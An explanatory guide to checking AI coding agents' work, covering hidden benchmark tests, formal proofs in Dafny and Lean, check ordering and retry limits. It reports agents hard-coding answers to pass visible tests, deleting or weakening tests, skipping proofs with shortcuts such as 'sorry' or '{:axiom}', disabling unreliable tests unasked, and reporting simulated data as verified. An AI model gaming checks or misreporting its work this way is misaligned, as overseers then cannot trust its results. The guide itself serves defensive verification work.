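In all these percentages, a patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's hidden tests. Developers wrote those tests to check their own fixes, so the tests don't always detect an agent's mistakes.

One issue called for a change to how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the developers' fix converts it. Their test used only a text password, so 25 agent patches that left out the conversion passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added a test with a numeric password, and all 25 failed.

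Yu and colleagues used language models to strengthen the tests for half of the benchmark's 500 issues. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

Earlier audits found lower rates. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one in which 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong. In another, 12.75% of 251 patches by a single agent were wrong but had passed. The audits covered different agents and used different methods, so the differences don't show that the problem is growing. Some of the patches that Yu and colleagues rejected may also be valid, because the models that wrote the new tests had access to the developers' fix. Yu and colleagues took steps to remove tests that depended on details of that fix, but Wu and colleagues caution that additional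 tests can reject valid alternative fixes as well as expose bad patches.

In another Django issue, a patch can fix the visible symptom but leave related code broken. The developers changed a function that makes text safe to display on a web page, and also updated the code that processes web addresses in that text. *Probe to Generate* (2026) reports that a patch with only the first change passes, because the tests never run the code that processes web addresses.

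### Tests that reject good patches

A test can also require behavior that isn't in the task description. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 issues that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each issue, and they found serious faults in the tests or task description for 59.4% of them.

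| Fault | Share of the 138 issues |
|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| The tests check features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one of these issues, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In another, the developers fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

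The 59.4% applies to issues that a strong model had trouble with, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. It amounts to about 82 issues, or 16% of the full benchmark, and any faults among the other 362 issues would raise that share. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the issues were flawed.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Software agents supervised by a researcher marked 27.4% as broken, and human engineers marked 34.1%. The faults included tests that were too strict and tests that let incomplete work pass. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, classifies 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable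 because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

A company's own test suite probably has similar faults if its developers wrote each test alongside one particular fix. When an agent's patch fails such a test, someone should check whether the requirement mentions the behaviour being tested. Otherwise, the agent may use its remaining attempts guessing a function name that only the test specifies.

### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

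Maintainers, the developers responsible for a project, may reject a patch that works because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks other features. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

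The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, so some rejections reflect differences of opinion between reviewers. METR therefore divided each agent's approval rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers approved 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted rate was 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the agents' passing patches. Averaged over five models, the approval rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality. They rejected others for breaking other code or failing to solve the issue, which better tests might have caught.

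Even when METR also counted patches that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the scores were still about half as high as those from the tests.

The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after review. The maintainers also had no access to the projects' usual automated checks. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. METR also expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems.

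In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This rate is far below OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI had selected issues that a strong model often failed, and 27 issues are too few for a precise estimate.

A linter can enforce some of a project's conventions, and regression tests can catch some broken features. Deciding whether a patch is clear and fits the project's design takes judgment, so a model judge or a person has to review the patch after the tests pass.

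### Visible and held-out tests

If an agent can see the tests and keep trying until they pass, it may satisfy them without doing the task. In the crudest case, it hard-codes the expected answer, so `split_refund` returns 1,500, 1,500 and 1,500 when the input is 4,500 and three, and nothing useful for any other input. It might also weaken or delete a test. More often, it makes a series of small changes aimed at whichever test is failing and ends up with code that works only on the tested examples.

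This can happen without any intention to cheat. Wu and colleagues describe an older study of two automatic patch-search programs, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Searching a larger set of possible patches sometimes produced fewer correct repairs, because the programs found a wrong patch that passed before they reached a correct one. Current agents choose their changes far more selectively, but resampling or training against visible tests carries the same risk.

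*Held-out tests* are tests that the agent can't see. The builder runs them after the agent has worked with the visible tests and chosen its final patch. Suppose an agent's patches pass the visible tests on 98% of tasks but the held-out tests on only 80%. If the two sets are equally difficult, the gap suggests that the agent fitted about 18% of its patches to the visible tests.

Both the held-out tests and their results have to stay hidden from the agent. If the agent receives an error message from a held-out test and tries again, it can fit its next patch to that test. The builder then needs a new test for the final check.

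Hidden tests can still be unfair. Hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified required function names that the task descriptions did not mention. A model may also have seen a public project's code during training. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. A model is less likely to have seen a company's private code.

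Property-based tests are a partial alternative, because the agent can see the rule without knowing which inputs the library will generate, so memorising the answer for 4,500 cents and three people no longer helps. But the rule has to cover the whole requirement. If `split_refund` gives the entire refund to the first person, the shares still add up, so the test needs a second rule that no two shares may differ by more than one cent.

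## Checking code and decisions with formal proof tools

A property-based test of `split_refund` might try thousands of inputs, but a proof can cover every input the function could receive. Someone first states a property in a formal language, for example that the shares always add up to the refund. A *proof checker* then confirms that the property follows from the code by valid logical steps. Specialists used to spend years on such proofs, which made them too expensive for most software. Language models can now write many of them, but a proof is useful only to the extent that the stated property matters.

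### Solvers and kernels

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus does a similar job for programs in Rust. In both, a programmer writes *preconditions*, which must hold when a piece of code starts, and *postconditions*, which must hold when it finishes. The tool turns the code and its conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an automated solver. The solver looks for an input that meets the preconditions but breaks a postcondition, and the code passes if the solver proves that none exists. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that programmers often still have to add hints, and that most of them lack the knowledge of logic needed to write them.

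In Lean and Rocq, a person or a model writes the proof, usually with help from automated tools, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step against the rules of the logic. A bug in the automated tools can't get a wrong proof accepted, because the kernel checks their output. A pass from Dafny, by contrast, depends on two large programs being correct, the solver and the translator that turns the code into formulas. The extra assurance from Lean and Rocq takes more work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* ranks tools like Lean as the most trustworthy in the field, but adds that even experts find the proofs slow and error-prone to write.

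A model can safely write a proof because the checker examines the steps regardless of who wrote them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Retrying is also safer than with an ordinary test suite, which a wrong program may pass after enough attempts. A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, so more attempts only raise the chance of finding a valid one.

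This holds only if the agent can't change the property or skip the proof. Dafny's `{:axiom}` annotation makes the verifier assume a statement, and `{:verify false}` turns verification off. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof and by default produces only a warning. A pipeline should keep the property in a file the agent can't edit and reject any proof that uses these shortcuts.

### The largest number in a list

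Suppose an agent has to write a method that returns the largest number in a list. Its first attempt, in Dafny, always returns 0:

```dafny
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition that the list isn't empty. For the list [5, 3, 7], the method returns 0 instead of 7, but Dafny reports no errors. The method has no postcondition, so Dafny has nothing to prove about its result.

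The agent then adds the postcondition `ensures result >= 0`. Dafny accepts the method again because 0 satisfies it. With this postcondition, Dafny would also reject a correct method, since the largest number in [−5, −3] is −3.

A correct specification needs two postconditions:

```dafny
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= result
```

The first postcondition requires the result to come from the list, and the second requires that nothing in the list exceeds it. The first alone would allow a method that returns whichever number comes first in the list, and the second alone would allow one that returns the largest number plus one. With both, Dafny rejects the method that returns 0 and reports that it could not prove a postcondition.

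The agent now writes a method that works:

```dafny
  result := nums[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |nums|
    invariant result in nums
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> nums[i] <= result
  {
    if nums[k] > result { result := nums[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
```

The `invariant` lines are hints for the solver. They state that `result` comes from the list and that none of the first *k* numbers is larger than `result`. The solver confirms that this is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. When the loop ends, *k* equals the length of the list, so `result` is the largest number in the list. Without these hints, Dafny rejects the code even though it is correct.

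| Postcondition | Method | Dafny's verdict | Result for [5, 3, 7] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Returns 0 | Accepted | 0 |
| Result is at least 0 | Returns 0 | Accepted | 0 |
| Result is in the list and nothing exceeds it | Returns 0 | Rejected | 0 |
| Result is in the list and nothing exceeds it | Correct loop without hints | Rejected | 7 |
| Result is in the list and nothing exceeds it | Correct loop with hints | Accepted | 7 |

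A rejection therefore means that the tool could not find a proof, and the code may still be right.

### Accepted programs with nothing to prove

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's accepted programs have a meaningful property attached. The researchers rebuilt an earlier pipeline in which a model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and translates it into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval ten times.

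Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a predicate (a named true-or-false condition) or a function in the specification. On two harder sets of problems, the figure was 2.7% and 2.3%.

The model was probably copying the example in its prompt, which showed a method without a postcondition, followed by some sample tests. Dafny assumes during verification that such tests pass, and the program checks them only when it runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people report such results, not the pipeline. Most of the programs did work, with 92.6% passing HumanEval's tests and 77.4% passing a stricter set. But a manager who read "99.1% verified" would not expect more than a fifth of the programs to fail the stricter tests.

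Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference does not by itself prove that a specification is empty. The correct specification for `Largest` would fail their check because its postconditions are written out in full, without naming a predicate. The check would also miss a predicate that is true of every output. It takes less than 10 milliseconds, so it can quickly pick out proofs for someone to examine.

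They also tested their own, stricter pipeline, which rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. It produces programs in Rust.

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

A specification that is too weak would explain such failures, but so would a fault in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

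A more direct method is to test the specification itself by running its postcondition on answers known to be right or wrong. For example, the weak postcondition for `Largest` accepts the wrong answer 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], so this test would expose the gap. In VeriContest, 1,316 programs were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 (40.7%) also passed specification checks that included this one. A correct program can have a specification that would also accept a wrong program. All these results come from a single model, and other models or prompts might produce better specifications.

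### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that fuzzes open-source software to find crashes.

The team took its specifications from existing fuzz tests. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library, and Rocq's kernel checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof establishes that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

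The work took a few weeks. It produced 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the average at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. People couldn't review that much text, but they don't have to, because the kernel checks every step. They still need to review the properties and the description of the computer on which the programs run.

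Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote patches for them. OpenNET's examples include a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. If a proof depends on a patch, its guarantee applies only to the patched version.

The proofs also apply only to programs with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, running under a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Anthropic is publishing some of the proofs, along with the specifications it could not prove and previously unpublished software the results rely on. It has invited others to verify the work.

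x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, but far more computers use it, including most servers. The x86 version of a library contains different machine code from the RISC-V version, so it needs its own proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof for a complete x86 program running under Linux.

A program can also satisfy the no-crash property and still give wrong answers. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would pass, unless its fuzz test also checked the output. For the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, Claude proved the stronger property that the code conforms to the format's published standard.

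Even a proof about a program's output doesn't cover the other software the program needs to run. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a version of zlib verified in Lean and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. Anthropic and Zellic reduce this risk by proving properties of the finished machine code, which removes the need to trust a compiler. They must still trust their models of the processor and the operating system.

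### What the checker can't confirm

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty lies in specification and modelling. They write for Runtime Verification, which sells verification and security audits and so benefits if customers believe that this work still needs experts. But much of the evidence they cite comes from other research groups.

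Researchers asked Claude to write a formal description of how the database etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the description in the original Raft paper. It passed every formal check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across the leading language models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

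A formal proof tool can accept a statement that doesn't match what people meant. Researchers gave a model the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model translated the step into Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable.

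Such errors are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% of the statements were faithful to the original. In another, model judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that models had written for Verus. Having a model review the specification therefore leaves many errors in place.

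The 123-library project avoided much of this difficulty. Its proofs are about the compiled code itself, so no model had to describe what the source code does, and the properties came from existing tests. The project shows how much models can do when a usable specification is available, which is consistent with the company's argument. For a library without such tests, somebody would have to write the properties first.

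A team that needs a formal model of existing code can test the model before proving anything. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean line by line. They compared each translation with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed each function before it counted as finished. So far, 4,071 functions have passed, about 16% of CPython.

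The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Tolmach and Klaus agree that formalizing code is a good way to find bugs. A bug report is useful if someone can reproduce the bug in the real program, even if the formal model has errors, whereas a claim that the program is correct requires both the model and the specification to be right.

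### Checking an agent's workflow

Proof tools can also check the plan an agent follows. In *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model annotates each step of a workflow with what it needs and what it should produce. Lean then checks that the earlier steps supply everything a later step needs.

One bug-fixing workflow ran every step in a fresh context, so the step that had to verify the fix lacked the evidence it needed from an earlier step. The Lean proof assistant flagged this fault. When Wang and colleagues let the steps share their history, GPT-5.2 solved 62% of 50 hard software issues, up from 52%.

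The proof assumes that a model call succeeds whenever it has the information it needs. Passing therefore shows only that the plan is consistent, and the agent can still fail while carrying it out. A later stage of *Lean4Agent* checks the record of each run, using code where possible and a model judge elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues compared Lean's verdicts with scores from a model judge, GPT-5.5, on 12 workflows. They ran each workflow with five other models and averaged the success rates.

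| Task | Lean's verdict | Average success | GPT-5.5's scores for the three workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | Passed | 58.3% | 2, 0, 8 |
| Fixing software bugs | Failed | 43.5% | 4, 5, 8 |
| Questions about AI papers | Passed | 36.6% | 7, 6, 2 |
| Questions about AI papers | Failed | 27.5% | 3, 2, 2 |

The judge's assessments mostly matched Lean's results for the paper-reading workflows. Among the bug-fixing workflows, the judge gave higher average scores to those that had failed, even though agents solved fewer problems with them. Its assessments often reflected the instructions but overlooked which information was available to each step. The comparison used only three workflows in each group and one judge, which is too few to establish how often either method is right.

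Before Lean can check anything, a model has to translate the instructions into formal conditions. Human reviewers checked all 1,460 conditions for these workflows and found 36 errors (2.47%), nearly all of them conditions that were too permissive. Correcting the errors did not change any of Lean's verdicts. The error rate is much lower than in the studies of mathematics and program specifications, perhaps because each condition describes a single step.

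### Checking decisions against a policy

Other systems apply logic to an agent's individual actions. Wang and colleagues describe VeriGuard, which uses an automated solver to check actions against safety policies, and ToolGate, which attaches preconditions and postconditions to tool calls.

A lookup and a comparison are enough to check a single refund. A proof tool becomes useful for questions about every possible case, such as whether any sequence of permitted refunds could break the policy.

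Suppose the refund desk's code checks only that each refund does not exceed what the customer paid for the order. A customer who paid $45 could receive $45 on Monday and another $45 on Tuesday, because each refund passes the check. The builder uses a solver to try to prove that the total refunded on an order never exceeds the payment. The proof fails, and the solver returns a counterexample in which a $45 payment is followed by two $45 refunds.

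The policy requires only that refunds are "never for more than the customer paid". A model could translate this as "no single refund exceeds the payment". The solver would then produce a valid proof that the code complies, even if the code lets the company refund the same payment twice.

Any remaining model error comes from this translation from prose to logic. *NOMOS* made the same kind of error when it reversed the telecom rule, which then blocked payment requests exactly when the agent needed to send them. A proof could have shown that the code enforced the reversed rule, but the code would still have blocked the wrong requests. Someone who knows the policy should therefore read the translated rules and test them on past cases with known outcomes, including awkward ones such as an order with two partial refunds.

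A solver also doesn't check the facts it is given. If a model judge wrongly decides that a kettle is defective, the solver can still prove that a refund follows from the policy. Whether a term like "defective" belongs in a formal rule is decided earlier, when the requirement is split into conditions.

### When a proof is worth its cost

Tests take less work than proofs and catch most common errors. Proofs are most useful when rare inputs can do serious harm. For example, a property-based test finds the missing cent in `split_refund` within seconds, and a proof would add little if the worst remaining error were a cent.

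A million random tests will almost certainly find a bug that affects one input in a thousand, but they have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one that affects one input in a billion. That may be acceptable when inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker searches for an input that triggers the bug. Fuzzing had missed all of the hundreds of bugs in the OSS-Fuzz libraries.

Formal verification can also find bugs that another model call misses. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that verifying important parts of the company's blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. This is the company's account of its own project, and it doesn't give a general catch rate for either method.

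The best properties for a proof are short to state, stay the same when the code changes, and apply to every input.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| The program never crashes or corrupts memory | A library that opens files from strangers |
| A total stays within a limit | Refunds on an order never exceed the payment |
| Two programs always agree | A faster function gives the same results as the trusted one |
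| One operation reverses another | Decompressing a compressed file restores the original |
| The code follows a published standard | A program that reads a standard file format |

Formal proofs work poorly for checking a web page's layout or the tone of a reply, because nobody can write down exactly what counts as correct. They also work poorly for a feature whose requirements change every week, since each change may require a new specification and proof. If the code depends on an outside service, the proof must rely on assumptions about how that service behaves, which may not hold.

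Formal proofs took a lot of work before modern AI. seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took experts years to specify and prove correct. In CompCert, a verified compiler for C, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Proofs are now much less work to write with models, but people still have to decide what to prove and maintain that specification.

Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk bet when there are concrete plans to adopt the verified code, though one that would still take considerable resources. In an agent pipeline, a similar choice would be the small piece of code that authorizes payments, because every refund passes through it and its main rule can be stated in one sentence. The builder can rely on tests for the rest of the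 agent's code.

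## Putting the checks in order and deciding when to stop

Once the builder has chosen a check for each condition, the program that runs the agent needs rules for which check runs first, what happens after a rejection, and when the agent should give up.

### The usual order

Most pipelines that combine several checks run them roughly in this order:

1. Cheap fixed checks, such as schema validation, lookups and date comparisons
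2. Costly fixed checks, such as a full test suite
3. A model judge, on whatever has passed so far
4. A person, for cases that are still doubtful or where a mistake would be serious

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes such a pipeline for agents that change code across thousands of software components. Programs format, build and test each change, then a model judge compares it with the original request. If a check fails, the agent can't open a pull request (a proposal to merge the change). Spotify added the judge because some agents did work nobody had requested, such as disabling unreliable tests. Spotify ran the judge on thousands of sessions, and it rejected about a quarter of them. The agent recovered in half of those cases. Spotify had not yet measured the judge's accuracy, so some of the rejections may have been mistakes.

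If an output has to pass every check, the order affects the cost but not the final verdict. Suppose check A costs *a* and rejects a share *x* of outputs, check B costs *b* and rejects a share *y*, and their verdicts are independent. Running A first costs a + (1 − x)b on average, and running B first costs b + (1 − y)a. A should therefore go first when:

a / x < b / y

The check with the lowest cost per rejection goes first. A date comparison costs almost nothing, so it should go first even if it rarely rejects anything. A test run that costs 0.4 cents and rejects 10% of outputs costs four cents per rejection. A two-cent judge that rejects 15% costs about 13 cents per rejection, so it should follow the tests. But a judge that costs 0.05 cents and rejects 5% costs only one cent per rejection, so it should run before the tests.

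The same formula works with time instead of money. A test suite that takes 20 minutes and rejects a fifth of the changes takes 100 minutes per rejection. A five-second judge that rejects one change in 20 takes 100 seconds per rejection, so it should go first.

Human review comes last because people's time is expensive and their attention declines. In its guide to Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic warns that after the tenth approval request, users are just clicking through without really reviewing.

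When an action can't be undone, every check has to finish before the action starts, even the slow ones. The gate in *Think Before You Act* checks only tool calls that change something and messages that end the agent's attempt. If a customer is waiting, the builder can run independent checks at the same time, which is faster but means paying for the judge even when a lookup rejects the call.

A revised output should go back to the first check, since a change that satisfies the judge may break something that had already passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system for improving prompts that works this way. When its judge rejects a change, the revised version must pass the fixed checks again before it returns to the judge.

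### Filtering candidates to save tokens

The order of checks matters most when an agent produces many candidates. In Jain and colleagues' method for choosing among patches, a trained model reads every attempt before any tests run. A similar pipeline for the coding agent DeepSWE-Preview, with 16 attempts per issue, used about 827,000 tokens per issue on this reading and another 208,000 on writing tests. Together, these exceeded the roughly 850,000 tokens used to generate the attempts.

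*LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the first reading with a filter that uses no extra tokens. As a model writes, it computes *hidden states*, lists of numbers that represent the text internally. The filter compares each attempt's hidden states with those saved from earlier successes and failures, adds the score of a small trained classifier, and keeps the higher-scoring half. Tests then eliminate more attempts, and the model reads only those that remain, usually about four.

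| Model that wrote the patches | Checking tokens per issue, original | With the filter | Issues resolved, original | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 1,035,000 | 392,000 | 59.3% | 60.1% |
| CWM | 930,000 | 467,000 | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| R2EGym-32B | 600,000 | 305,000 | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| R2EGym-14B | 575,000 | 291,000 | 43.3% | 43.0% |

With 16 attempts per issue, the filter cut checking tokens by 49% to 62%. With four or eight attempts, the first three models in the table resolved 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points fewer issues with the filter than with the original method. A better verifier can justify the tokens it uses. When a different trained model read all the R2EGym-32B attempts, the pipeline resolved 49.7% of issues, more than it did with the filter.

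Most of the saving came from having the model read four attempts instead of 16, so a simpler filter may be enough. Keeping the half of the attempts with the fewest steps resolved 47.6% of issues for R2EGym-32B, almost the same as *LatentSift*, but it fell further short for DeepSWE-Preview, at 58.4%. Any pipeline can count steps, whereas the providers of most commercial models don't give customers access to hidden states.

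An early filter can be crude when there are many candidates. Discarding half of DeepSWE-Preview's attempts at random left a correct patch for 93% of the issues that had one, compared with 98% for *LatentSift*. The refund agent proposes one call at a time, so a crude filter would block correct refunds.

### What a rejection has to do

A rejection improves the result only if it changes what the pipeline does next. It should:

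- stop the output from going any further
- name the condition that failed
- give the agent the evidence it needs for a repair, and little else
- count against a retry limit
- lead to *abstention* (stopping without an answer and stating which check refused) or to a person once the limit is reached

The first requirement means that the verdict has to bind the controller, the code that decides what runs next. Anthropic distinguishes written instructions in Claude Code, which are advisory, from *hooks*, scripts that run automatically at set points. The program that Yu and colleagues place in front of tool calls is also binding. In their simulated attacks, it refused the attacker's call every time the agent attempted one. The agent could change its plan and try again, but it couldn't overrule the program.

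Wahi's rule is that a fixed check's rejection stands even if the model judge approves. An early prototype shows why. It rewrote a judge's instructions to bring the judge's ratings of code closer to human ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, so the judge returned text without any ratings, and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Because the human ratings averaged close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions. A fixed check that rejected any instructions without a scoring guide would have prevented this. The case comes from one engineer's report on his own systems.

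Wahi's rule suits fixed checks that rarely reject correct work. When the rule-based mathematics graders rejected an answer, asking a model was better than treating the rejection as final.

Evidence returned to the agent should be short. Spotify's programs extract the relevant error lines from long build logs and return only a brief message when everything passes. At the refund desk, "$45 paid, $20 already refunded, $45 requested" is more useful than the customer's whole account history.

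Developers differ on how long the agent should keep this feedback. *Think Before You Act* shows it for one attempt and then deletes it, so old criticism doesn't build up. Wahi keeps it in the conversation so the model can avoid repeating a mistake, but warns that the model may learn to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task. Anthropic advises users to start a new session after two failed corrections, because by then the conversation is full of failed attempts.

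### Retry limits and abstention

Retry limits differ in what happens when the agent reaches them. For example, Anthropic's *Get structured output from agents* describes a tool that prompts the agent to retry when its data doesn't match a schema, and eventually returns a named error instead of data.

| System | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wahi's prompt improver | Three attempts for each kind of rejection | It restores the last good version |
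| Anthropic's schema validation | A set number of retries | It returns a named error |
| Afoud and Wu's agent | A fixed number of rejections at each level | It abstains and names the level that refused |
| Claude Code's stop hook | Eight blocks in a row | The turn ends although the check still fails |
| *Think Before You Act*, calls that change something | Two revisions | The next proposal runs unchecked |

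The last two systems keep the agent from getting stuck in a loop, but they let unchecked or failing work through. That may be acceptable when a developer will read the code later, but a payment needs a limit that ends in a refusal or a handover to a person.

Some rejections shouldn't lead to a retry. If a refund request arrives on day 45, rewording the call won't bring it within the 30-day limit, and a second attempt only gives the agent a chance to find a way around the rule. The controller should instead have the agent explain the refusal to the customer. For repairable faults, the retry limit should be low, since work that passes on a later attempt is less likely to be right.

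An agent can also give up too early, so *Think Before You Act* checks handovers to a person too. On phone-support tasks, the check looks for required troubleshooting steps that the agent hasn't tried. With the full set of checks, all eight agents did better on these tasks, and the share of tasks they solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The study doesn't isolate the handover check's effect. The researchers turned this check off for airline tasks because it flagged 26% of the handovers in otherwise successful runs.

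The builder must also decide what happens when a check breaks. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant with 25 fixed checks, where a check that crashes has no effect, so a bug can't block good work. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) treats an unreadable verdict from a model checker as no objection. Engineers call this *failing open*. Failing open suits a courtesy check, but the refund should wait if the payment lookup fails.

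### When verdicts are only advice

Wang and colleagues' November 2026 study of 95 failed multi-agent runs suggests that agents often fail to act on evidence of an error. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of these 60 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that they were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

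A model judge that only adds its opinion to the conversation may have as little effect as the evidence did in those 60 runs. The agent can agree with the objection and continue as before. To prevent the error, the controller has to block the step until the check passes or the agent reaches the retry limit.

A response may change the agent's next action without correcting the error. In a typical case, the system detected that it was in a loop and made a new plan, but kept the false assumption that had caused the loop. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error. A rejection therefore has to send the work back to the stage where the error began.

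These shares apply only to failed runs, and nobody has yet measured how well the Claude model that annotated them agrees with human annotators. In a partial check on 88 runs where people had earlier marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the origin of the error within one step of that mistake 59% of the time.

A text search of the original records, which doesn't depend on the annotation, showed that 26 of 58 runs by one system crashed when a provider's content filter blocked a call. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written, when it should have reported that there was no answer.

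### The VReAct pilot

Afoud and Wu's pilot from September 2026 tested binding checks on questions that require several lookups in a row, such as finding the son of an explorer known only by the coast he explored. An 8-billion-parameter model did all the work in five set-ups. The fixed checks rejected answers that, for example, were missing, had the wrong type or came from a tool error.

| Set-up | Runs | Correct | No answer |
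|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fixed checks and loop controls | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Fixed checks, loop controls and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| The same with model judges | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The two unchecked set-ups never answered a question. Half of their runs reached a 12-step limit. The other half had no step limit and kept calling the same tool until the model provider cut them off. The checked agent without a planner answered eight of ten questions and abstained on the other two.

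Afoud and Wu counted a correction when a check rejected an answer and then accepted a different one. The fixed checks rejected answers 24 times, which led to eight corrections, while the judges rejected answers three times, which led to one. The judges' correction involved the row of dots that later became the basis for an eighth rule.

The pilot is too small for firm conclusions. It used five questions, and repeating them gave identical results, so the eight correct answers cover four questions. The checked set-ups also had three loop controls that the unchecked ones lacked, which blocked repeated tool calls, ended runs that produced unreadable output and shortened long tool results. Since the plain agents failed by repeating the same call, blocking repeated calls might have prevented much of the failure on its own. The pilot therefore doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

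It does show how a judge can waste retries. The judge that reviewed plans rejected all five it received, on the grounds that a plan did not "guarantee" that two descriptions meant the same person or place. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so rewriting the plan couldn't help. After the allowed number of attempts, the controller dropped the plan and had the agent answer directly. Plans seemed to do harm anyway, since only one of the 12 runs that followed a plan was correct, compared with 12 of 15 checked runs without one.

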